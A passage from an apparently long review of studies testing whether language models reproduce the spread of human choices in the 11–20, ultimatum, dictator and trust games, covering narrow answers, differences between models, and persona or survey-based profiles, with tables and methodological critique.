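The match was also fragile. Changing the prompt's content or the sampling settings shifted the share of Qwen3-32B's requests that were for 17 by up to 44 percentage points. Bin Tareaf treats such results as descriptive because each altered condition had only two runs of 50 games. Even so, they make it doubtful that the model has a stable representation of how people play.

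### Narrow and unstable answers in larger models

Larger commercial models also gave a narrow range of answers in the 11–20 game. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024, later published in PNAS), Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave the game to eight models in 1,000 separate sessions each. They used a temperature of 0.5 but report about the same results at 1. All eight models' answers differed significantly from those of the original players.

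GPT-4 asked for 19 every time, including when the researchers repeated the test six months later. Claude 3 Sonnet asked for 20 almost every time in April 2024 but for 19 almost every time in October, even though the researchers specified the same version of the model. A person with settled views would be unlikely to change like this, so the result also counts against treating the model as one consistent player.

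GPT-3.5's requests varied more than those of the original human players, with a standard deviation of 2.6 compared with about 2. Its average request was 15.5, while theirs was about 17. Gao and colleagues compared each model's distribution with the human one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, not much better than GPT-4's 0.50, so its wide spread brought it little closer to the human distribution.

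The researchers recruited another 143 people in the United States and gave the models the participants' age, sex, race, income, education, religion and other details, but the models' answers became no more varied or humanlike. GPT-4 still requested 19 every time when it was told that it was a human player.

Changing the language of the prompt affected the answers. GPT-4 asked for 20 almost every time in Chinese, but for 19 in English and, nearly always, in German. We can't tell whether this resembles a cultural difference, because Gao and colleagues had no matching samples of people who played in those languages. A researcher could easily mistake such a change from one fixed answer to another for a cultural effect.

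Some answers may have come from misunderstanding the game. Explanations from both Claude 3 models sometimes had the bonus rule backwards, with the bonus going to a player who asked for one shekel more than the other player instead of one less. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes gave 12 or 15 as the request that would earn the maximum. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice, but if a model did have the rules wrong, its choices would not be a good test of imitation.

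Gao and colleagues also tested the models' familiarity with the game by asking each one for the instructions 100 times. Accuracy was close to zero for the 11–20 game but between 75 and 100% for the beauty contest, a better-known game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. Earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as many steps ahead as people in the beauty contest, and Gao and colleagues suggest that memory may explain that success. The same concern applies to the ultimatum game, which is also very well known.

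But published results can also make a model's answers more varied. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 access to the original article, the divergence between its answers and the human distribution fell from 0.50 to 0.13. The article contains the full distribution of choices, which most writing about a game leaves out. So whether imitating the literature produces narrow answers depends on what the literature contains.

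The researchers could statistically distinguish every model from people except GPT-4o after fine-tuning (further training) on the 108 human choices, with reasons reconstructed from the article. This version had a divergence of 0.015. Because it had trained on the same distribution they compared it with, the result shows that it can produce the human spread, but not that it can predict human choices in a new game. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from many psychology experiments, varied its answers but still had a divergence of 0.20.

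### Supplying the missing mixture

The mixture formula from the first section suggests two ways a model could fail to reproduce human choices. It might not predict correctly how each kind of person plays, or it might predict this correctly but give nearly all the weight to one kind. Results in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) suggest that the weights are a large part of the problem in the 11–20 game.

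Researchers gave GPT-4o prompts describing players who reason different numbers of steps ahead, and chose how often to use each prompt based on the original human data. At temperature 1, the mixture closely matched the human distribution. It also predicted people's choices in variants of the game better than GPT-4o did without these prompts. In four new games based on smaller ranges of numbers, it reduced prediction error by 53 to 73%.

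Trying enough prompts could produce such a match. Manning and Horton showed this by building other mixtures from historical figures, personality types and instructions to choose particular numbers. These sometimes matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others. A description of how someone reasons still applies when the numbers change, unlike an instruction to ask for 17.

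A larger experiment tested the mixture on 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 that the researchers had generated, with 4,500 people playing one game each. In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the uninstructed model did, and 1.48 times as much as an established economic model in which players reason different numbers of steps ahead. The language model therefore contributed something beyond the theory in its instructions.

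This success makes narrow answers look less like ignorance of how different people play, at least for GPT-4o in games of this kind. The model could play several kinds of people when instructed, but didn't mix them in human proportions on its own. The result still doesn't support the idea that models purely imitate people, because the researchers supplied the kinds of players and took their proportions from human data, and a pure imitator would need neither.

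## Offers above half and differences between models

The models Bin Tareaf tested made average offers ranging from 20 to 60 out of 100, although several of them gave nearly the same answer each time. Treating each model as one person and pooling the answers might therefore recover the human spread. The chatbots that Xie and colleagues compared were too similar for this to work, but other groups of models differ much more.

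In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game. Average offers were 8% for GPT-5 mini, 23% for Gemma 3 27B, 33% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 44% for Llama 3.3 70B, 62% for Mistral 7B and 68% for Llama 3.2 3B. The mean of the six averages is 39.7%, almost exactly the human average. Their standard deviation is 21 points, somewhat more than the 15 assumed earlier for people.

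Human offers cluster between 40 and 50%, but only Llama 3.3 70B had an average offer in that range. Even this average is misleading, because the model offered nearly everything in some conditions and nearly nothing in others.

### Three kinds of offer

Araujo and Uhlig used sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself in half of the prompts and advised a user who had the money in the other half. The other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers did 50 separate runs for each combination of model, sum and players. They had begun with 100 but found that the answers varied too little to need so many.

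The table shows average offers at $10, in percent. We calculated them from the paper's regressions, which fit a straight line across the four sums, so they are approximate. Three fell slightly outside the possible range and appear as 0 or 100.

| Model | Plays an AI | Plays a person | Advises a user facing an AI | Advises a user facing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
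| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 54 | 50 | 10 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 100 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 78 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 81 | 100 | 85 |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish profit-maximizing, humanlike and "altruistic" patterns, the last with offers well above half. They don't count how often each occurred, but the averages in the table give a rough idea. Ten of the 24 are 17% or less, four are close to half, and ten are 57% or more. Only the last column has people on both sides, as in the human experiments, and in that column only DeepSeek's average is close to what people offer.

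Each tenfold increase in the sum at stake lowered the average offers of DeepSeek, Mistral and the two Llama models by 5 to 13 points. Gemma's offers rose by about 6 points, and GPT-5 mini's did not change significantly.

For four of the six models, most of the variation came from these changes to the prompt. DeepSeek's offers had a standard deviation of about 19 points overall, but the sum and the types of player explained 94% of the variance. That leaves a standard deviation of at most about 5 points within a typical prompt. The prompt explained much less of the variance for GPT-5 mini and Mistral, whose offers still had standard deviations of about 10 and 20 points after accounting for it.

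The models gave a short reason before each offer. The usual reason for offering the minimum was that a rational responder would accept any positive amount. The reasons for equal splits were fairness and giving both players a reason to accept. The reasons for offers above half were mostly about avoiding rejection. Mistral advised a user with $10 to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, on the grounds that this made a payoff above zero more likely. Some reasons misused game theory, such as by calling a very generous split a Nash equilibrium. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason may not be what produced the offer.

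### Why offers above half matter

Many of the narrow answers in earlier experiments could come from a model that imitates people but gives the most common human choice too often. GPT-4's repeated offer of $50 fits this explanation. This narrowing makes common offers more common and rare offers rarer, without changing their ranking by frequency. In the invented population, half is the most common offer and nobody offers more, so no amount of narrowing would produce an offer of 70. Some real people offer more than half, but narrowing would make these rare offers even rarer.

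GPT-5 mini's offers of almost nothing are also rare among people. But textbooks present such offers as game theory's prediction, so a model could have learned them from texts about the game. That explanation works less well for offers of 70%, which game theory doesn't predict and which are unusual in experiments.

A model that offers more than half could still be imitating people. In the mixture formula, it could put nearly all its weight on one unusually generous kind of person, whose typical offer would then be the model's most common offer. But such people are rare, so human frequencies alone would not give them that much weight, and something else must have changed the weights. Araujo and Uhlig suspect post-training, which rewards models for being helpful and polite, but they did not test any model before and after it.

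A misunderstanding could explain some of the most extreme offers. The prompts describe the whole sum as money "to distribute", while the required answer format uses "distribute" for the other player's share. A model might therefore have entered the whole sum as the other player's share. But Mistral advised keeping $1 and giving away $9, so at least some generous offers were intentional.

Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral offered more than half on average in response to English prompts about dollars that mentioned no society. They were probably not imitating a society where people offer that much. Whale hunters in Lamalera offered 58% on average, but even there the most common offer was half. A model that imitated people in the frequencies found in its training text would be unlikely to reproduce the offers of such an unusual group by default.

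Another possible explanation is that the models want to earn money but overestimate the risk of rejection. In the revised abstract of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig say that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". If a responder accepts an offer of x out of 100 with probability A(x), the proposer earns on average

(100 − x) × A(x).

A proposer who offers 70 out of 100 earns at most 30. An equal split earns 50 if accepted, so offering 70 is more profitable on average only if fewer than 60% of responders would accept half. Mistral's offer of 90 would be more profitable than an equal split only if fewer than 20% would accept half. In the classroom data that Mei and colleagues used, an offer of half succeeded 92% of the time. A very cautious proposer might pay something to avoid the 8% risk of rejection, but offering 70 instead of 50 cuts the proposer's own share by two fifths.

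The models' answers as responders also make this explanation doubtful. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10, but the minimum it would accept from one was about 2%. Mistral's average acceptance threshold was 47%, so a responder like itself would usually have accepted an equal split. The models may still have predicted other players' responses badly. But a model that only imitated human offers would not need to predict responses, because people's offers already reflect their guesses about rejection.

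Offers above half may also be limited to certain models. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and two versions of Gemini. Their average offers were all between 30% and 47%, with none of the earlier extremes. Gu attributes this to post-training that has moved models towards human norms, but the two studies tested different models, so other differences could also be responsible.

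The contrast between these studies shows a basic problem with using models as a sample of people. The apparent population depends on which models the researcher chooses. Five averages between 30 and 47% can have a standard deviation of at most about 8 points, while the standard deviation for the six models in Araujo and Uhlig is 21 points.

### Ten models and a high-stakes experiment

A comparison with people who read the same instructions is more informative. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) adapted an experiment that Andersen and co-authors had run in villages in northeast India. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or from less than two hours' wages to about 1,600 hours' wages. The instructions explained that a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and that the proposer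 should then offer the minimum. The 458 human proposers offered 19% on average, about half the well-known average of 40%. A model that imitated people would have to take account of this advice rather than repeat the usual figure.

Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, with 150 answers in each condition, and added a sum of 200,000 rupees. They also ran a dictator game with similar instructions but had no matching human data for it. Their main text names two of the models as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, while their appendix lists them as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The table uses the names in the main text.

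One version of the ultimatum prompt added a sentence telling the model to respond as if it were human. The table shows how this sentence changed the average offer, in percentage points. The last two columns give the standard deviation of offers without and with the sentence, calculated from the variation that the paper's regressions don't explain.

| Proposer | Average offer (%) | More in ultimatum than dictator game | Change with extra sentence | Spread without | Spread with |
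|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | No data | No data | 13 | No data |
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | Yes | +0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | Yes | +0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | No | −6.7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | No | +5.1 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | Yes, except at the highest sum | −2.5 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 23 | No | +15.0 | 14 | 11 |
| Opus 4.1 | 20 | Yes | +20.7 | 15 | 3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | No | +30.3 | 13 | 18 |
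| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Yes | +7.7 | 8 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | No | +3.4 | Under 3 | 3 |

These models resemble a human population more closely, but only in their overall figures. Their averages have a mean of 24% and a standard deviation of 15 points, not far from the human figures of 19% and 13 points. With 200 rupees to divide, however, six models averaged 35 to 44% and three averaged less than 3%. Only GPT-4, at 18%, was close to the human average of 17%.

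People were probably not divided in the same way. If everyone had offered either 2% or 40%, an average of 17% would imply a standard deviation of about 19 points, but the human standard deviation at this sum was about 12.

People also offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell at every step, and they started at just 6%. Opus 4.1 matched people's average across all the sums and had a similar spread, but its offers at particular sums could be far off. It offered 37% of 200 rupees, compared with people's 17%, and 8% of 2,000, compared with their 14%.

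Several individual models varied their answers about as much as people did. The instructions may have encouraged this variation by recommending selfishness while asking for a human response. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning about how much of 20 rupees to offer moves between 1, 5, 8 and 10 before settling on 5. This looks more like one undecided player than a sample of people with different preferences. The reasoning also mentions typical offers and rejection rates from published experiments, so the model was drawing at least partly on what people have written about the game.

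### More generous when rejection is impossible

Human proposers usually give more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Five of the models did the same, although one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not at the highest sum. The other five gave more as dictators on average. GPT-4 gave 48 to 50% as dictator but offered only 17 to 32% in the ultimatum game.

Fear of rejection can't explain why offers rise when nobody can reject them. This doesn't settle why other models offer more than half, since none of these ten averaged above half in either game with the original prompt. The instructions for both games recommend giving the minimum, but the ultimatum version argues at greater length that a responder should accept it. That longer argument may have lowered the ultimatum offers of models such as GPT-4, even if they understood the rules.

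### What a request for human answers changes

Adding a sentence that asked for human answers moved most of the models' offers further from those of the people in the experiment. Opus 4.1 had been close to the human average, but the sentence raised its offers to about 40% and reduced their standard deviation from 15 points to 3. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% every time. DeepSeek-R1 moved closer to the human average but still offered less than people did.

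Both versions of the prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and the extra sentence only repeated this near the end. A model that accurately predicted how people respond to these instructions should not have changed its answers so much. Opus 4.1's offers of about 40% suggest that the reminder led the model to reproduce the usual published average rather than the behavior of people who had just read advice to offer the minimum.

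Nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees. GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 reduced their offers by about 15 points. Earlier earnings had no significant effect on the human proposers' offers.

### Whether wider answers have a human shape

Smaller models can come closer to the human spread without help from other models. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 100 answers per role from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used five roles from the study by Mei and colleagues, including the dictator and both ultimatum roles. The table gives the average standard deviation across the five roles, as a percentage of the range of possible answers.

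| Player | Average standard deviation | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23.1 | Does not apply |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Llama's answers varied almost as much as people's, even though its temperature was lower than GPT-4o's. DeepSeek's low temperature may partly explain why its answers varied so little. Llama's average gifts and ultimatum offers did not differ significantly from the human averages, although as a responder it accepted less than people did.

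A model can match the average and standard deviation of human choices and still have a different distribution. Many human dictators give either nothing or half, but a model could produce the same two figures with gifts that few people choose. The win rate is a poor measure of overall similarity, but it can reveal some of these differences. A model with exactly the human distribution would win as often as it lost against a randomly chosen human, so wins and ties together would make up at least half of the comparisons. Llama fell below half in two of the five roles, so its answers in those roles did not have the human distribution, however widely they varied.

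GPT-4o passed the same test in every role, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that more advanced models are more humanlike. But its choices showed almost no spread in some roles. It gave $50 in every dictator game and, as responder, accepted as little as $1 every time.

Llama's answers were not simply random either. In a separate task, each model made 25 decisions about dividing points between itself and another player, at different exchange rates. Wang and colleagues scored how well each set of decisions fitted a single stable preference. Llama scored 0.968 out of a maximum of 1 when it made the decisions one after another in a conversation, significantly above random choice and slightly above the range of 0.860 to 0.967 in human experiments. Its score fell to 0.756 when it had to make all 25 in a single answer.

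These scores don't show whether Llama's separate runs represent players with different preferences. A model could choose its first answer at random and then stay consistent with it, since it can see its earlier decisions in the conversation. Researchers could have each simulated player play several games and check whether generosity in one predicts generosity in another, as it should if the variation reflects differences between people. Wang and colleagues collected only one decision per run in the games, so their data can't be used for this test.

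## Simulated players given human profiles

Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o descriptions of players who reason in different ways, and its answers in the 11–20 game then varied much as people's do. They chose those descriptions to suit that kind of game. A more general approach is to collect profiles of many real people and have a model answer as each of them. If a model can reproduce how different people play but gives one kind of player too much weight, profiles drawn from a human population should restore the missing spread.

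### The spread within each persona

Suppose that human offers have a standard deviation of 15 points and that demographic details explain 5% of the variance. This is a generous figure for a few demographic details, since sex explains less than 1% of the variance in dictator gifts. By the law of total variance, the standard deviation of the group averages is

√(0.05 × 15²) = √11.25 ≈ 3.4.

If every persona offered its group's average, the simulated offers would have a standard deviation of only 3.4 points. The other 95% of the variance lies within the groups, where the standard deviation is √213.75, or about 14.6. A model that imitates people accurately should therefore vary its offers almost as much when it plays one demographic persona repeatedly as when it plays the whole population.

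The table shows how this works with two groups of equal size and an overall average of 40.

| Players | Group averages | Deviation within each group | Overall deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.6 and 43.4 | 14.6 | 15 |
| Personas that offer their group's average | 36.6 and 43.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Personas that exaggerate the gap | 25 and 55 | 0 | 15 |

The last simulation has the same average and standard deviation as people, but only because it makes the gap between the groups 4.5 times too large. To show that personas work, researchers therefore need to check the gap between groups and the spread within each persona, as well as the overall spread.

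### Measured traits in the ultimatum game

Profiles can contain much more than demographics. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) took theirs from Econographics, a survey in which Chapman and co-authors used real money to measure the economic behavior of 1,000 people in the United States. Its 21 indicators include altruism, trust, patience, several kinds of risk aversion, and dislike of having more or less than someone else. Each simulated player received one respondent's scores and that person's age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test.

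A second version of the profile kept the demographic details and the test result but only six of the indicators. These were reciprocity, antisocial punishment (punishing people who have behaved well), two measures of risk aversion, ambiguity aversion (dislike of unknown probabilities) and overprecision (too much confidence in one's own estimates). The prompt gave the scores as numbers, with 0 as the average and 1 as one standard deviation above it. For example, one 50-year-old woman scored −0.13 on reciprocity and 0.82 on antisocial punishment.

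Kitadai and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 simulated players in each condition. The players divided 100 coins worth 10 cents each. Responders faced 1,000 offers sampled from the classroom experiments that supplied the human data. The table gives the published Wasserstein distances from human play, which the paper scales by 10⁻². We calculated the last column, which compares the better of the two profiles with no profile.

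| Model and role | No profile | Six traits | 21 traits | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 33% |
| GPT-4o, responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 | 64% |

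Profiles brought every model's choices closer to people's in both roles, but the improvement was much larger for responders. Without a profile, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins. With a profile, they rejected more low offers, and their acceptance rate rose gradually as offers approached half, as it does among people.

Unlike the similar curve that Aher and colleagues found, this one must reflect differences between the simulated players. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a player with a given profile should respond to an offer the same way every time. Acceptance can then rise gradually only if players with different profiles start accepting at different offers.

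The profiles had mixed effects on proposers' offers. Claude's offers spread out below 50 and looked more like people's. GPT-4o's most common offer moved from about 40 to 50. Gemini had offered 40 almost every time without a profile, and with either profile its offers clustered sharply around 50, so the profiles changed its usual offer but added little variation.

Kitadai and colleagues suggest that proposers are harder to simulate because they must anticipate the responder's reaction, which depends on more than the proposer's own traits. But the profiles included several measures of risk aversion, which should affect how a proposer weighs the chance of rejection. The models may have had relevant information but not used it as people would.

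### What the improvement in fit can show

The temperature also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Without profiles, all 1,000 proposers received the same prompt at temperature 0, so their offers could hardly vary. Some of the spread that the profiles added might have appeared without them at temperature 1. This probably matters less for GPT-4o, which varied little even at temperature 1 in Wang and colleagues' games.

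When simulated players are given profiles, temperature 0 removes the spread within each persona and leaves only the differences between personas. If the 21 traits explained 30% of the variance in human offers, players who each made the average offer for their traits would have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. To reach the human standard deviation of 15, the model would have to make the effect of the traits 1.8 times too large. A close match to the human spread at this temperature could therefore be a sign that the model exaggerates the effect of the traits.

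The distances are also puzzling. If they were fractions of the 100 coins, Gemini without a profile would be only about 1.5 coins from people. Because it always offers 40, people's offers would then have to be within 1.5 coins of 40 on average, but Kitadai and colleagues describe them as close to 50. The distances therefore can't be between amounts of money, and the paper gives no other unit.

One possible explanation is that the calculation took the share of players making each of the 101 possible offers, sorted these shares by size, and compared them without regard to which offer each belonged to. A player who always made the same offer would then have a distance of 2(1 − h)/101, where h is the share of people who make the most common offer. With h at 25%, this gives 0.0149, the same as Gemini's published figure. If this explanation is right, always offering 40 and always offering 50 would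 score the same, and the proposer distances would measure only how concentrated the offers are. The plotted offers and acceptance rates are safer evidence than the percentages in the table.

The study is also limited because the traits and the game results came from different people, as Kitadai and colleagues acknowledge. It can show that the simulated population resembles a human one, but no distance measure could show whether a respondent's simulated counterpart plays as that respondent would.

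### World Values Survey profiles

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) used profiles that don't mention generosity or fairness. Its simulation framework, Light Society, turns World Values Survey records into short descriptions, such as one of a 60-year-old woman in Andorra who was born in Spain, works in sales, has two children and considers herself lower middle class. The ultimatum experiments were far smaller than the billion-agent simulation in the title, which modeled how opinions spread and used a small neural network in place of most calls to the language model.

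In a single round of the ultimatum game, the simulated proposers offered 41.0 out of 100 on average, within the 40 to 50% that Guan and colleagues cite for people. Guan and colleagues treat this as evidence of humanlike bounded rationality, meaning that the players depart from strict self-interest as people do. But the average doesn't show that the profiles had any effect, because Qwen2.5-14B offered 40 on average without a profile in Bin Tareaf's experiment, and hardly varied its offers.

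Guan and colleagues compare only the average with human results. Their published histogram combines all 3,000 offers from a separate experiment in which 300 pairs played ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. If it fell steadily, the combined offers would have a standard deviation of about 4 points even if every proposer behaved identically. The histogram therefore mixes changes over time with differences between players. A histogram of the single-round offers would be a better test of whether the profiles reproduce the human spread.

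The fall in offers may not be typical of people either. Guan and colleagues consider it consistent with repeated ultimatum experiments, but half was still the most common offer after ten rounds in two of the four cities Roth and colleagues studied. The students in that study did, however, change partners between rounds.

### Age, sex and social class

Light Society also produced differences between groups in the trust game. In this game, one player sends part of $10 to another, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Simulated players with more education or a higher social class sent more, and those aged 16 to 34 sent more than those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano produced the same patterns for education and class, although the overall amounts sent differed. This similarity is weak evidence about people, because the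 two models were probably trained on similar text.

Guan and colleagues report that the age gap became clearer as they simulated more players, and describe this as a scaling law. But these were single games between strangers, so adding players shouldn't change how much the young or the old send on average. Simulating more players measures the model's tendencies more precisely but doesn't make them more like people's. Guan and colleagues recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test on people.

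Human evidence suggests a more complicated pattern. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which men were slightly more trusting than women as first movers, and a large German experiment in which men's trust rose and then fell with age, while age had no effect on women's trust. Comparing only the youngest and oldest players would miss that peak.

Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas in the dictator and ultimatum games, varying gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. They compared each persona's average choice with that of the same model without a persona. Across four models and five roles, about 36% of the 280 comparisons showed a significant difference. The share was highest for ultimatum responders, at 52%. Occupations changed choices more often than the other details did (48% versus 26%).

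These percentages don't show whether the effects were large or humanlike. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in every dictator game without a persona, so even a consistent one-dollar change would be statistically significant. Changing the answer format from an open question to multiple choice produced a significant difference in 55% of comparisons, more often than adding a persona did. To test whether the model imitates people, researchers would have to compare the change for each persona with the difference between the corresponding groups of people.

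Corazzini and colleagues found only small differences between Gemma-7B's male and female personas as proposers. Average offers were between 46 and 48% of the sum in every pairing. Within games of the same size, the standard deviation of offers was about 6% of the sum when the responder was male and 8% when the responder was female, roughly half the 15% assumed for people. The human evidence makes a small gap between men and women plausible, so the main shortfall is that offers vary too little within each persona.

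Gender personas also allow a test that needs no human data. Under the mixture formula, the model's average without a persona should lie between its averages for men and women, provided the two personas cover the players it would otherwise simulate. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the male and female personas both moved the answers in the same direction. Gemma-7B may have the same problem, since its acceptance threshold was close to 1 without a gendered persona but about 1.5 for both men and women. Adding a persona may have changed how the model approached the game, apart from any information about the player's sex.

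### Exaggerated groups and flattened individuals

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) object that personas exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences within them. One possible cause is that writers rarely state their own demographic details, so text that names an identity is usually about someone else. Wang and colleagues explain that a model given a persona may therefore answer as outsiders describe the group rather than as its members would. In an economic game, this would make every simulated member of a group play like the group's stereotype.

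Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, make a related argument about what they call the "average persona". They argue that putting varied personas into a simulation doesn't guarantee varied behavior. They reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with some form of human evidence. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found less variance than among people. The review covered papers from leading conferences and highly cited work, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

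Wu and colleagues attribute the low variation in simulated behaviour to training that maximises the probability of the text, which they say rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. This explanation is doubtful, because such training minimises log loss, which is lowest when a model gives rare answers probabilities that match their true frequency. Their evidence that the variation is too low doesn't depend on this explanation.

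Peng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with those people on 164 outcomes, mostly attitudes and decisions outside economic games. On 154 of the outcomes, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's. The researchers also tested personas with only 14 demographic details and a version with no personal information.

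| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the answer scale. Giving the model the full profile helped it rank people relative to each other, but brought its answers hardly any closer to theirs than giving it demographics alone.

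A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variance, close to the 5% in the example above. Best guesses that accurate would vary only about a fifth as much as people's answers, which could explain some of the narrowness.

Peng and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers based on full profiles differed by an average of 0.132 from answers based on demographics alone, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. But two sets of answers from the same model will tend to be similar if each set varies little, whether or not the answers are stereotypes. Full profiles also include the demographic details, so some similarity is expected. A larger gap between simulated groups than between the same groups of real people would be more direct evidence of exaggeration.

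Exaggeration is not inevitable. Aher and colleagues found a gap of 40 percentage points between titles, but Gemma-7B's gap in offers was at most 2 points. Flattening can occur without exaggeration, and it needs a different remedy. More detail about each person might correct a stereotype, but repeated answers must vary to restore the spread within a persona.

Wu and colleagues also argue that simulations with too little variance can still be useful for studying broad collective patterns. Even if they are, they may not reproduce the frequencies of human choices. Wu and colleagues point to a similar gap in research on simulated survey respondents. Argyle and co-authors found that GPT-3, given real people's profiles, reproduced many of the relationships between demographics and political attitudes. Bisbee and co-authors later found that ChatGPT's answers could match average opinions but varied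 much less than real respondents' answers. A model can therefore get the differences between groups roughly right without reproducing the variety within them.

### When the profile supplies the answer

A different objection applies to profiles that describe a person's generosity or sense of fairness. If a prompt calls someone generous and the model gives generously, the model may only be following an instruction. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), for example, told simulated dictators to care only about fairness, the total payoff or their own payoff, then had them choose between two fixed divisions of money. They chose consistently with those instructions.

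In one of these games, 52% of people chose 400 each, while a player who cared only about the total would always choose the other option. A researcher could match the human result by describing 52% of the simulated players as caring about fairness and the rest as caring about the total. But the proportions would come from the human data, and the model would only have to follow the two descriptions.

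Even a profile that seems demographic can hint at how to play. A persona in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) describes a 35-year-old teacher in Sydney as patient and nurturing. If she sent a large amount in the trust game, those adjectives might explain it better than her occupation. They also put the stereotype in the prompt, so the model can't be solely responsible for it.

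The objection also partly applies to the Econographics profiles. The full version includes altruism and dislike of having less than others, which are close to what the ultimatum game measures. The shorter version leaves both out, yet it reduced the published responder distances by 36 to 64%, which suggests that the improvement didn't depend entirely on direct descriptions of fairness. However, the shorter version's six traits still include reciprocity and a form of punishment, and rejecting a low offer is a way to punish the proposer.

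People's traits help predict their choices in games, so a trait related to the game can still provide a fair test of whether a model translates traits into behavior to the same degree as people do. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) tested this by gradually changing the strength of three personality traits (honesty-humility, agreeableness and emotionality) while a model divided $100 with an anonymous coworker. The order and strength of the traits' correlations with giving reportedly matched human studies, and emotionality had no effect. This match suggests that the model reproduces the average effect of each trait, but it doesn't show whether simulated players with the same trait level vary as much as people do.

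*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* divided human participants into more and less altruistic groups by their choices in a dictator game, then compared their behavior in a trust game with that of models told to be unselfish or selfish. Each persona therefore has a human comparison group. However, all the human participants were women, and "selfish" could describe someone more extreme than the less altruistic half of a sample.

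The Econographics experiment would have been more informative if the same people had completed the survey and played the ultimatum game. Researchers could then leave the game choices out of the profiles and check whether each person's real choices were closer to those simulated from their own profile than to those simulated from a randomly chosen respondent's. If the model had learned only the overall distribution, both would match equally well on average. Running each profile repeatedly at temperature 1 would show whether the simulated choices varied as much as those of people with similar traits.

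## Simulated members of six small-scale societies

Profiles that describe a society rather than an individual can test the other half of the imitation hypothesis, that a model's choices should shift with culture as people's do. In the most direct experiment of this kind, González Bonorino and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer as a member of each of six societies. Henrich and colleagues had already collected human data for five of them: the Machiguenga, Hadza, Tsimané, Orma and Aché. González Bonorino's team knew of no economic game experiments with the sixth, the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil.

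They conclude that the simulated players qualitatively resemble the real ones. The counts in their appendix show that the six profiles produced different answers, but most of these differences do not match those between the real societies.

### From web pages to yes-or-no answers

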